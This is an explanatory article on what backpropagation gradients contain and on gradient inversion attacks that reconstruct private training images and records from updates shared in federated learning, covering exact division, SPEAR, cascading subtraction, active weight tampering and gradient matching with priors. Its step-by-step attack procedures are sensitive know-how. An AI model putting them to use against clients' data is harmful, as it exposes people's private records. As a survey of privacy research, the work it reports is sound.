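# What Gradients Reveal About a Neural Network's Inputs and Internal Representations

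## What does a backward pass compute?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, most of them called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a class label or a guess at the next word. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, and calculates how a small change in each weight would change that error. These sensitivities, one per weight, make up the gradient, and the procedure that computes it is called backpropagation, or the backward pass. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with new examples, often many times.

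The backward pass computes each gradient from the training example and the numbers that the network computed while processing it. Someone who sees a gradient may therefore be able to reconstruct the example, which is a privacy problem when people train a model jointly by sharing gradients instead of data. Researchers also use gradients to find out which parts of an input or a network an answer depends on. In both uses, it is easy to confuse presence, extraction and explanation. A gradient can contain information that nobody knows how to extract, and extracted information may not explain why the model behaves as it does.

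### From input to loss

Most networks are stacks of layers. A linear layer takes a vector x (a list of numbers) and computes

z = xW + b

where W is a table of weights, with a row for each input number and a column for each output number, and b is a vector of further parameters, the biases. Written out for one output number, zₖ = Σⱼ xⱼWⱼₖ + bₖ. Some papers write Wx + b instead, which turns every matrix below on its side and changes nothing else. Between linear layers the network applies a simple non-linear function to each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without such a step the whole stack would collapse into a single linear layer. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is its activation, and the run from the first layer to the last is the forward pass.

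The last layer of a classifier produces a score zₖ for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), and the loss measures the error as a single number. The usual loss for classifiers and language models is cross-entropy, L = −log pₜ, where t is the correct class. It is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training programs usually average the loss over a batch of examples before changing the weights.

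### Three derivatives and a product

A derivative is a rate of change. If the loss has a derivative of 1.4 with respect to some weight, raising that weight by a tiny amount raises the loss by about 1.4 times that amount. By the chain rule, rates along a path multiply. Suppose an output number rises by 2 for each unit increase in a weight, and the loss rises by 0.7 for each unit increase in that output number. The loss then rises by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for each unit increase in the weight. If a weight affects the loss along several paths, the derivative is the sum of the products from each path.

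Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, and "gradient" can refer to any of three results. The weight gradient, which training uses, is the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's weights. The error signal, written δ, is the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output z. Many papers call it the vector-Jacobian product, or VJP. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a hidden state, because it plays the same role in the backward pass as activations do in the forward pass. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of one of the network's outputs, with respect to the network's input, such as the pixels of an image.

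For a linear layer the error signal and the weight gradient are closely tied. The weight Wⱼₖ affects only one output number, zₖ, and it does so at the rate xⱼ. By the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to Wⱼₖ is xⱼδₖ. Collecting these entries in a table gives

∂L/∂W = xᵀδ

which is the outer product of the layer's input and its error signal: every input number times every error number. The bias bₖ affects zₖ at the rate 1, so the bias gradient is simply δ. To continue backwards, the program needs the derivative of the loss with respect to x, and this is δWᵀ. Multiplying each entry by the slope of the non-linear function at that point gives the error signal of the layer before. At the first layer there is nothing further back, and δWᵀ is the input gradient. Each step reuses the error signal from the step before, so the program never has to trace separate paths from each weight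 to the loss. It does have to keep the activations from the forward pass, because they appear as x in every product.

With more than one example, each contributes its own product and the products add up:

∂L/∂W = Σᵢ xᵢᵀδᵢ

In a language model, the sum runs over every token (a word or a fragment of one) in every text in the batch. When the loss is an average over B examples, each term is also multiplied by 1/B. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, include that factor in the error signals, so the formula keeps the same form.

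This sum limits the rank of a weight gradient. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Each product xᵀδ has rank at most one, because all its rows are multiples of δ. Adding such a matrix to another raises the rank by at most one, so a weight gradient with N terms in its sum has rank at most N, whatever the size of the layer. Katz and colleagues prove this for a prompt of N tokens. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has a weight gradient with four million entries, but if the prompt has ten tokens, ten pairs of vectors containing 50,000 numbers in total determine all the entries.

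The rank can fall below N, the number of terms, when some of the inputs or error signals are linear combinations of others. If that does not happen, the layer is large enough, and nobody has added noise, the rank equals N. Bouros and Liavas point out that an observer can then usually determine the batch size from the gradient of a fully connected layer.

### Where the error signal starts

The recursion needs a starting point, the error signal at the logits. Substituting the softmax into the cross-entropy loss gives L = −zₜ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). The second term has the derivative exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) with respect to zₖ, which is just pₖ. The first term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. So

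δ = p − y

where y is the one-hot target, a vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The entry for the correct class is negative (or zero, if the network is certain and right), the others are positive or zero, and together they sum to zero. The more confidently wrong the network is, the larger the error signal.

A network with two inputs, two classes and a single linear layer is small enough to work through by hand. Let the input be (2, −1), the rows of the weight matrix W be (0.3, 0) and (−0.2, 0.05), the biases be zero, and the second class be correct.

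| Quantity | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | xW + b | (0.8, −0.05) |
| Probabilities | softmax of the logits | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Loss | −log 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Error signal | (0.7, 0.3) − (0, 1) | (0.7, −0.7) |
| Bias gradient | same as the error signal | (0.7, −0.7) |
| Weight gradient | input times error signal | rows (1.4, −1.4) and (−0.7, 0.7) |
| Input gradient | δWᵀ | (0.21, −0.175) |

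The first row of the weight gradient is 2 × (0.7, −0.7) and the second is −1 × (0.7, −0.7). Dividing the first column, (1.4, −0.7), by the first bias entry, 0.7, gives the exact input. The weights affect the weight gradient only through the probabilities but appear directly in the input gradient, so an observer can learn different things from the two gradients.

One training step subtracts 0.1 times each gradient from the weights and biases. The same input then gives logits of (0.38, 0.37), and the probability of the correct class rises from 0.30 to about 0.50. Each logit has moved by 0.42 in the direction opposite to its error signal. More generally, *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) shows that after a step on one input, a linear layer without biases shifts its output for that input along −δ, in proportion to the squared length of the input.

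Suppose the batch also contains the input (1, 1), with the first class correct. The network gives that class a probability of about 0.51, so the error signal is (−0.49, 0.49) and both rows of the weight gradient are (−0.49, 0.49). The sum over the two examples has rows (0.91, −0.91) and (−1.19, 1.19). Its rank is still one, because with two classes every error signal is a multiple of (1, −1). The rank bound is only an upper limit, so anyone who took the rank for the batch size would be wrong here. Dividing the summed weight gradient by the summed bias gradient no longer returns either input.

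### Transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, in a table with a row for every token in the vocabulary. It then carries one vector per token through a series of blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the scores into proportions. The layer then mixes the values in these proportions and passes the mixture through a fourth matrix. Each attention layer runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, using two linear layers with a non-linear function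 in between. The vector between the two linear layers is typically four times as long as the input vector.

Neither layer replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. After the last block an output matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, which are the model's scores for what comes next. (Transformers also rescale their vectors at several points, a detail that the formulas here leave out.)

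The weight matrices in these blocks are all linear layers, so the product formula applies to each of them, with one term per token. Addition has a derivative of one, so an error signal at the end of the residual stream reaches every earlier block directly, as well as through the layers in between. Attention carries error signals from later tokens to earlier ones. Katz and Wolf derive that the error signal at a token's value vector is a sum over that token and all later ones, weighted by the attention proportions from the forward pass. A loss on the final token alone therefore produces error signals throughout the prompt, except in the last feed-forward layer. No attention follows that layer, so only the final token has a non-zero error signal there, and the weight gradient has rank at most one.

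### What a gradient can contain

In a network without random components, the input, the target and the weights determine the gradient. Anyone who has all three can compute it, so it gives them no additional information. The general principle is the data processing inequality. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) gives the standard form: if z depends on y only through x, then the mutual information between z and y is at most that between x and y. Mutual information measures how much someone with unlimited ability to analyze one quantity could learn from it about another.

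McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, use the principle to reassure readers that updates computed from private data can never contain more information than the data and "will generally contain much less". The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the case. As they note in a footnote, if a model's input is a record of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. The gradient's size does not protect the data either. One network in their experiments has 1,663,370 parameters and classifies images of 784 pixels, so its gradient has more than 2,000 numbers for every pixel of a single image.

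The theorem also doesn't cover how much work it takes to use the information. Turgeman and Tirer prove that when a classifier learns two classes from limited examples, first projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, in a way that keeps the classes as far apart as before, lowers its (approximate) error rate for any finite training set with equal numbers from each class. The projection adds no information, and a perfect classifier would gain nothing from it, but it removes noise that a real classifier would have to average out. A gradient can help in a similar way. In the worked example, the bias gradient gives the size and direction of the network's mistake, which someone with the input, the target and the weights would have to run a forward pass to find.

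The principle also doesn't imply that gradients become steadily less informative from layer to layer. Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, point out that each layer's gradient depends on the next layer's gradients, the previous layer's activations and the current weights. Because each step back brings in new activations, the gradients don't form a simple chain along which information can only shrink. For this reason, and because real attackers have limited computing power, they measure usable information, which is what a given family of attackers can extract.

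### Who sees gradients

An organisation that trains a model on its own machines normally discards each gradient after using it. Gradients reach other people mainly through federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed for training on data that stays on users' phones. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants, or clients. Each computes an update on its own data and returns only that update. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the client's number of examples, and applies the result to the model.

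Federated learning has two main versions. In FedSGD, each client sends the gradient of one batch, which in the original proposal is all of its data. In FedAvg, each client takes several training steps and sends back the changed weights. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. A client with 600 examples that passes over them five times in batches of 10 takes 300 steps before sending anything. The server has the weights it sent out, so it can subtract them from the returned weights to get the change. If the client took a single step of known size, the server can compute the gradient from that change. After 300 steps, the server can recover only a sum of gradients, all but the first computed at intermediate weights it never received.

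The European Union (2025), in a data protection report on the technique, lists applications in hospitals, on phones and watches, and in cars. It warns against assuming that the exchanged updates are anonymous. It also judges that reconstructing the original data will not be straightforward and in most cases may not be possible, so it asks for an assessment of each system. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recover training images and sentences from gradients, which they write that people had long believed were safe to share. They also note that when participants exchange gradients directly, without a central server, any of them can attack its neighbours.

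How much an attacker can learn depends heavily on what the attacker may do. A passive (or "honest-but-curious") attacker follows the protocol and only studies the updates it receives. An active attacker also alters the model before sending it to clients, so that their updates reveal more. According to Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, active attacks can reconstruct data more accurately, but clients can inspect the model for signs of tampering, whereas a passive server does nothing that a client could notice. Most deployed systems assume a passive server, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). An active attack's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how much a passive server can learn.

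Researchers with access to a model's weights can compute gradients themselves. They choose the input and the target, so they use gradients to learn about the model, not to uncover a private example. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count gradients, weights and activations as part of "white-box" access, and argue that auditors need such access to interpret models thoroughly. Anyone can have it when a developer publishes a model's weights, but it is rare for the leading proprietary models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited", and evaluators often can only send queries and read the replies.

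## When can an input be calculated exactly from a gradient?

If the batch holds one example and the network begins with a fully connected layer that has a bias, an observer can calculate the input by dividing a column of that layer's weight gradient by the matching entry of its bias gradient. A fully connected layer is a linear layer in which every input number affects every output number. In the worked example, the first column and first bias entry give the input, as do the second column and second bias entry. The unknown error signal is a factor in both gradients, so it cancels. The observer needs one output with a non-zero error signal, but not the label, the loss or the weights. If the layer has no bias, every column is still a multiple of the input, so the observer loses only the scale.

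The same division works at deeper fully connected layers, but there it returns the activation that entered the layer, not the original input. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, so division alone doesn't recover the image. *R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) works backwards through such a layer. It first uses division to recover the activation that entered the fully connected layer, then uses the known weights to carry the error signal back to the convolution's output. Each entry of the filter's gradient then gives a linear equation in which only the pixels are unknown, and with enough filters there are enough equations to solve for the image. Because the method starts with the division, the version derived in the paper needs a batch of one.

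### What a batch does to the ratio

With several examples, the numerator and the denominator are both sums. For output k the division gives

Σᵢ δᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ δᵢₖ = Σᵢ αᵢₖxᵢ, where αᵢₖ = δᵢₖ / Σₗ δₗₖ

This ratio is a weighted mixture of the inputs, and Bouros and Liavas point out that the weights α always add up to one. The ratio lies on the line through the inputs if there are two, on the plane through them if there are three, and so on. It need not lie between them, because error signals can have opposite signs. For the batch of (2, −1) and (1, 1) in the worked example, the ratio is about (4.3, −5.6), with weights of 3.3 and −2.3. A layer with many outputs yields many such points, which together can determine the line or plane but not where on it the inputs lie.

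The ReLU often removes this obstacle. Its slope is zero wherever it outputs zero, so an example that doesn't activate a unit (one output number of the layer together with its ReLU) has no error signal there and adds nothing to either sum. If only one example in the batch activates a unit, both sums contain only that example's term, and the division recovers the example exactly, however large the batch.

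If every unit were active on a random half of the examples, the chance that a given unit was active on exactly one example in a batch of 100 would be about 10⁻²⁸. But real units differ greatly in how often they are active. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, attribute these differences to the average image of the batch. A unit whose weights align with the average image is active on nearly every image, while a unit whose weights point in the opposite direction is active only on unusual ones. Unusual images are therefore the most exposed to exact recovery. In their batches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, these images were noticeably darker than the rest.

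### The convex-hull limit

Some examples in a batch may be impossible to isolate, whatever weights the attacker chooses. A unit is active when xw + b is positive, where w is its column of weights and b its bias, so its boundary is a flat cut through the space of inputs, with the active examples on one side. To isolate an example, a cut must separate it from all the others. That is possible only for the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every example. In two dimensions, these are the points where a rubber band stretched around all the examples would change direction.

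*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound how many examples any method based on isolation can expect to recover from one gradient, given a batch of n random examples with d features. The number grows at most like n^((d−1)/(d+1)) for points spread evenly through a ball, and at most like (log n)^((d−1)/2), which is far slower, for points from a normal distribution. With d fixed, the recoverable share of the batch falls towards zero as the batch grows.

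The protection this gives depends on d. With two features, the exponent for the ball is 1/3, so a thousand records would have only some tens of corners. With the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, the exponent is 0.999, so the theorem rules out very little. Diana and colleagues note that images tend to lie near surfaces of much lower dimension, which could lower the success rate further. Being a corner is necessary but not sufficient, because the network must also happen to have a unit that separates that example from the rest. The bound covers only methods that isolate examples from the full batch, and the methods that follow avoid it in different ways.

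### Unmixing the whole batch at once

Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, start from the low rank of the weight gradient. Stack the B inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their error signals as the rows of a matrix D, so that the weight gradient is XᵀD. Standard linear algebra splits the gradient into a product PQ of the same shape, but not the right one, because infinitely many such splits exist. They all differ by an invertible B × B matrix, so there is exactly one matrix M for which

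D = MQ and Xᵀ = PM⁻¹

This holds if the batch size is no larger than the layer's input or output dimension and both X and D have full rank. For twenty colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, it reduces the number of unknowns from about three million to the 400 entries of M.

To find M, the attack uses the zeros that the ReLU leaves in D. In a freshly initialised network about half the entries are zero. Each row of M says how to combine the rows of Q to get the error signals of one example, and the attack looks for these rows one at a time:

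1. Pick B − 1 units at random and find the combination of Q's rows that is zero at all of them. This fixes the combination up to scale.
2. Compute the combination at every other unit. If some example was inactive at all the chosen units, the result is normally that example's error signal, and about half its entries are zero. Otherwise it is a blend of several error signals with far fewer zeros, and the attack discards it.
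3. When there are enough candidates, select B of them and use the bias gradient, which is the sum of the rows of D, to set their scales.
4. Calculate the inputs and run them through the layer. Each should activate exactly those units at which its error signal is non-zero. If not, swap candidates or keep sampling.

On a network with 200 units per layer, the attack recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 ImageNet images up to numerical error, in under three minutes each, even at 720 × 720 pixels. It used no knowledge of what images look like. The first step limits the batch size, because a given example is inactive at all B − 1 chosen units with a probability of only about 1/2^(B−1), so each extra example nearly doubles the search. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 draws on average. At 24 examples, the success rate on the same network fell to 63% because more batches reached the limit of two billion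 draws. Dimitrov and colleagues prove that, with exponential time, the method would recover much larger batches with high probability, so the gradient still contains the information at that point and only the search fails.

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random draws with optimization. From each of a million random starts, the attack adjusts a combination of fixed length to minimize the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours combinations with many zeros. The running time now grows polynomially with the batch size, and the width of the layer becomes the main limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack on a layer of 1,000 units recovered every batch of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 units, it recovered every batch of 150 and either 7% or 77% of batches of 210, depending on the optimizer.

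Neither attack suits most tables of records, such as census or medical data, because the batch can't be larger than the number of columns, and these tables often have only a few dozen.

### Recovering one example at a time

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi return to isolation, but they don't stop when the isolated examples run out. Anyone who knows an example and its label, and has the model, can compute what that example contributed to the gradient and subtract it. What remains is the gradient of a smaller batch, in which other examples may be isolated. The attack repeats four steps:

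1. Divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every unit. Some of the results are real examples and the rest are mixtures.
2. Run each candidate through a copy of the model. For every possible label, calculate the bias gradient that the candidate would have produced at the units where it appeared, and compare this with the observed one. A real example with its correct label matches exactly. A mixture should match with no label, because no single example produced it.
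3. For the candidates that pass, compute the first-layer gradient and subtract it from the observed one.
4. Start again with the remainder, and stop when no new candidate passes.

The second step finds the label and certifies that the candidate is a single example rather than a mixture. This check is essential because subtracting a mixture would corrupt every later result.

Suppose a batch contains three examples, A, B and C, and the layer has three units.

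| Unit | Active on | First ratio | After subtracting A | After subtracting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | nothing left | nothing left |
| 2 | A and B | mixture | B | nothing left |
| 3 | B and C | mixture | mixture | C |

Isolation alone would recover only A. The pattern in the table could arise with B halfway between A and C, and then no unit in any network could isolate B at first. Once A is removed, B is a corner of the convex hull of the remaining inputs. The convex-hull bound still holds in each round, but the hull shrinks as the attack removes inputs. The same procedure appears in error-correcting codes, where a decoder recovers a message from sums of randomly chosen parts of it.

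A passive attacker can do all this with the gradient of an unaltered model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested it on a randomly initialised network with 1,000 units in its first layer, and recovered the following average shares of each batch:

| Data | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
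| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (motion-sensor records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The results vary widely, and the headline figure, recovery of 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, is among the best. The sharp fall in recovery between batch sizes of 128 and 256 is typical of a cascade, which either keeps exposing new examples or stalls. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive rounds and then found no more. The cascade's percentages are shares of examples, while the SPEAR++ figures count complete batches, so the two are not directly comparable. With 1,000 units on CIFAR-10, though, the cascade still recovers most of a batch of 128, while SPEAR++ recovers no complete batch of 150.

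For the exact calculation to work, the network must begin with a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU, and most image classifiers and language models don't. The network must also use the cross-entropy loss, and the attacker needs the gradient of a single batch, as in FedSGD. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers and FedAvg to future work, and they ran their passive tests only on randomly initialised networks.

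### A proof without ReLU zeros

All the batch methods so far depend on zeros that a ReLU creates. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, show that other networks can leak whole batches too. They consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), where wⱼ is the weight vector of hidden unit j, aⱼ its output weight and σ the non-linear function. With the squared loss, and leaving out constant factors, the gradient for aⱼ is

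gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢσ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the network's error on example i. If the layer is wide and its weights are random, rᵢ hardly depends on any one unit. The numbers gⱼ are then slightly noisy values of a single function, g(w) = Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ), at many random points w, and the inputs are hidden in the shape of that function.

Differentiating g three times brings out three factors of each input. Averaged over random w, the third derivative is a cube of numbers whose entry in position (j, k, l) is

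Σᵢ cᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖxᵢₗ

with a constant cᵢ for each example. The attacker can't differentiate g directly, but a result known as Stein's lemma gives the same average if the attacker multiplies each gⱼ by a fixed cubic polynomial in wⱼ and averages over the units. The last step splits the cube, a third-order tensor, into one term per example. A matrix has infinitely many such splits, which is why SPEAR needs the ReLU's zeros to find the right one. A third-order tensor has only one when the inputs are linearly independent, so the terms must be the inputs, up to scale. For some non-linear functions the third-order average vanishes, and the method needs the fourth order instead.

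The proof assumes normally distributed weights, linearly independent inputs and a sufficiently wide hidden layer. The required width grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of input features, and also increases with batch size. For deeper networks, the main construction also lets the server choose the weights of earlier layers so that they preserve the input. Wang and colleagues describe a version with random weights for activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which lose no information.

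These conditions are far from a typical trained model, but the result shows that a gradient alone can determine a batch, without prior knowledge of what the data look like. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this was impossible. Their attacks had failed without such knowledge, but that may only mean the algorithms were too weak. Wang and colleagues also note that reconstruction is NP-complete in general, even for a single example, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network, and exact recovery depends on special structure in the weights or the gradient.

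### What an active attacker gains

An active attacker can create that structure by altering the network's weights. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, found that an attacker can recover significantly more examples by altering the weights so that units are rarely active. But this attack relies on isolation alone, so the convex-hull bound applies to it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi combine altered weights with subtraction. By changing how many examples activate each unit, they raise the recovery rate for ImageNet batches of 300 from 12% to 98%, still using a single gradient and no sample of similar data.

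An attacker who can query the same client repeatedly can also recover examples deep inside the hull. In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana and colleagues move a unit's boundary through the data from one round to the next and use the differences between the gradients to recover batches of up to 4,096 examples. The client must take part in every round with the same data, which is plausible for a hospital but much less so for a phone.

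Recovering an example is also less useful if the attacker can't tell it from a mixture, which is usually easy with photographs but can be hard with census records. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, ran the earlier attack on 2,048 records from a US income dataset. After four rounds it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. Their new attack adds a test that checks how the contribution to the gradient from the slice of data between two neighbouring boundaries changes when the rest of the network changes. If the slice holds one record, its contribution is always a multiple of that record, but if it holds several, their proportions shift and the contribution changes direction. The full test compares each slice with finer slices from the next round, and under mild assumptions it is correct with probability one. The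 new attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and verified them in the twelfth, with no false records. The earlier attack took 20 rounds, even with its main setting tuned to the data.

All these attacks need a fully connected layer that receives the input more or less unchanged, and some earlier ones insert such a layer, which a client could notice. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alters only the weights and biases. It uses a fully connected layer already present deeper in the network and obtains the activations of individual examples by the usual division. To recover an input from its activation, it assumes that the data are compressible, as photographs, speech and text embeddings usually are, and looks for the input with the simplest compressed description that fits. The paper reports up to seven times the PSNR of earlier attacks (PSNR is a logarithmic measure of how closely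 an image matches the original). But an activation often has far fewer numbers than the input, and ReLUs discard more information, so many inputs may fit equally well. The method can therefore no longer calculate the input exactly, although the error of its estimate can be bounded.

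## What can be recovered by searching for an input with a matching gradient?

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, and most batches don't meet the conditions for exact recovery. An attacker can still search. Anyone who has the model can compute the gradient that a guessed input would produce, compare it with the observed gradient, and adjust the guess until the two agree. Researchers call this gradient matching:

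1. Start with an image x of random noise and, if the label is unknown, a random label y.
2. Run the forward and backward passes on the guess to get its gradient, g(x, y).
3. Measure the distance between g(x, y) and the observed gradient, g*.
4. Compute the derivative of that distance with respect to every pixel, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat until the distance stops falling.

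The fourth step differentiates the result of a backward pass, so it needs second derivatives of the loss. The weights stay fixed and the input changes, the reverse of ordinary training.

The best-known early version is Deep Leakage from Gradients, the 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues. It minimizes the squared distance

‖g(x, y) − g*‖²

over both the image and the label. On four sets of small images, the mean squared error of the reconstructions was below 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An earlier attack exceeded 0.2. Batches were harder, partly because the order of the images doesn't affect the gradient, so a batch of N images has N! equally good solutions. The search converged quickly only when it updated one image at a time.

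These results came from favourable conditions. Zhu and colleagues replaced the network's ReLUs with sigmoids so that the second derivatives would exist everywhere. All their experiments used randomly initialised weights, although they wrote that the attack works at any point in training.

### Matching direction instead of distance

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the method to deep, trained networks with ReLUs. They take the label as known and minimize

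1 − ⟨g(x), g*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖) + α TV(x)

The first two terms are the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the gradients. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already fits an example, while its direction carries more information about the content. In a trained network most gradients are short, so the squared distance between two of them is small even if they point in different directions. TV(x), weighted by α, is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for noise and low for most photographs. Geiping and colleagues also replaced the L-BFGS optimizer with Adam, which relies less on the objective being smooth.

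The two methods were compared on 100 small photographs using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error, so an increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenth of the MSE.

| Method | Small smooth network, untrained | Small smooth network, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, L-BFGS | 46.3 dB | 13.2 dB | 10.3 dB | 6.9 dB |
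| Cosine distance, total variation, Adam | 18.0 dB | 18.1 dB | 19.8 dB | 14.0 dB |

The older method is far better on the untrained smooth network, the kind Zhu and colleagues designed it for, and much worse everywhere else. In a separate test on ten images and a trained ResNet, the full new method scored 20.1 dB. Going back to the squared distance lowered the score to 15.1 dB, and going back to L-BFGS lowered it to 5.1 dB. Dropping the total variation lowered the score by only 0.2 dB, well within the margin of error.

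Cosine distance isn't always better. *See through Gradients* (2021) reports that squared distance worked better for recovering batches of ImageNet photographs. It also reports that penalizing unnatural-looking images clearly improved reconstructions that had been noisy.

Geiping and colleagues also recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs, one at a time, from a trained network with 152 layers. The results varied greatly between images. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, but they recovered almost nothing from a picture of a black swan. When they tried to recover 100 small images from their averaged gradient, only a few were recognisable.

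### Hidden help for the attacker

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that this attack depended on labels and batch-normalisation statistics that a server may not have. An attacker can often infer the labels from the gradient, but when several images in a batch shared a label, an attacker using the methods of the time could not determine how many did. Batch-normalisation statistics are the mean and variance of a layer's inputs over the current batch, which many image networks use to rescale those inputs. The code by Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker these statistics for the private batch, although federated learning doesn't require clients to share them.

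Huang and colleagues then withheld the statistics but still gave the attacker the labels. The attacker had to estimate the statistics from the guessed images, guided by averages over all the training data. For batches of 16 small photographs, the average LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is higher for less similar images, rose from 0.41 to 0.49, and the images lost detail but stayed partly recognisable. For a single ImageNet photograph, even the best of five attempts was unrecognisable. Later researchers attacked medical images without being given the statistics, but *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* notes that they relied on assumptions about anatomy that don't readily transfer to ordinary photographs.

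### Different images, nearly the same gradient

A close match is good evidence that the search has found the original input only if few other inputs would match as closely. Geiping and colleagues point out that if a network fits several examples perfectly, their gradients are all zero, so nobody can tell the examples apart by their gradients. They also tested a network whose filters wrap around the edges of the image, so that its output doesn't depend on where an object is. The attack could no longer recover the object's position. In both cases the information is missing from the gradient, so a better search would not help.

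Near-ties, where different inputs produce almost the same gradient, are more common. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang et al., 2025) compared the gradient of a batch of four images with the gradient of one image in it. The cosine similarity was about −0.03 when all four labels differed and 0.95 when all four were the same. In the same-label case, four copies of that one image would therefore closely match the batch's gradient, even though three of the four images would be wrong. As the number of images sharing a label rose from none to four, the PSNR of the reconstructions fell from 22.0 to 14.0 dB.

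The attacked network can itself supply details that the gradient doesn't determine, even without a separate model of what images look like. Geiping and colleagues noticed that reconstructions from trained networks drifted towards typical features of the class. A grouse had bluer feathers than in the original image, and an owl had larger eyes. Objects also moved, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. The researchers attribute the movement and duplication to training on shifted and cropped copies of images, which makes a network less sensitive to position.

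Bouros and Liavas narrow the search by using more of the gradient rather than adding assumptions about images. Their attack keeps the cosine distance and the total variation, and adds a penalty for guesses whose activations lie off the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent given by a fully connected layer's gradient ratios. This improved reconstructions substantially in some settings.

### Generators as priors

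A stronger way to choose among matching images is to consider only realistic ones. The attacker can do this with a generator, a network trained on a large collection of pictures to turn a short vector z into an image G(z). Searching for the z whose image has the right gradient involves far fewer unknowns than a search over pixels, and every candidate looks plausible. The generator serves as a prior, an assumption about what the private images are like.

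The private images must resemble the generator's training data. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021), a search over z alone failed completely on faces when the generator had been trained on images of animals and vehicles. The paper's attack, GIAS, therefore searches for z first and then adjusts the generator's weights so that it can produce images it originally could not. The paper also shows how to train a generator from the gradients of 200 participants over four rounds, so an attacker without suitable pictures may still be able to obtain one.

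A generator can also invent detail. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, and reports that the model tends to hallucinate in the last steps, when it adds fine detail.

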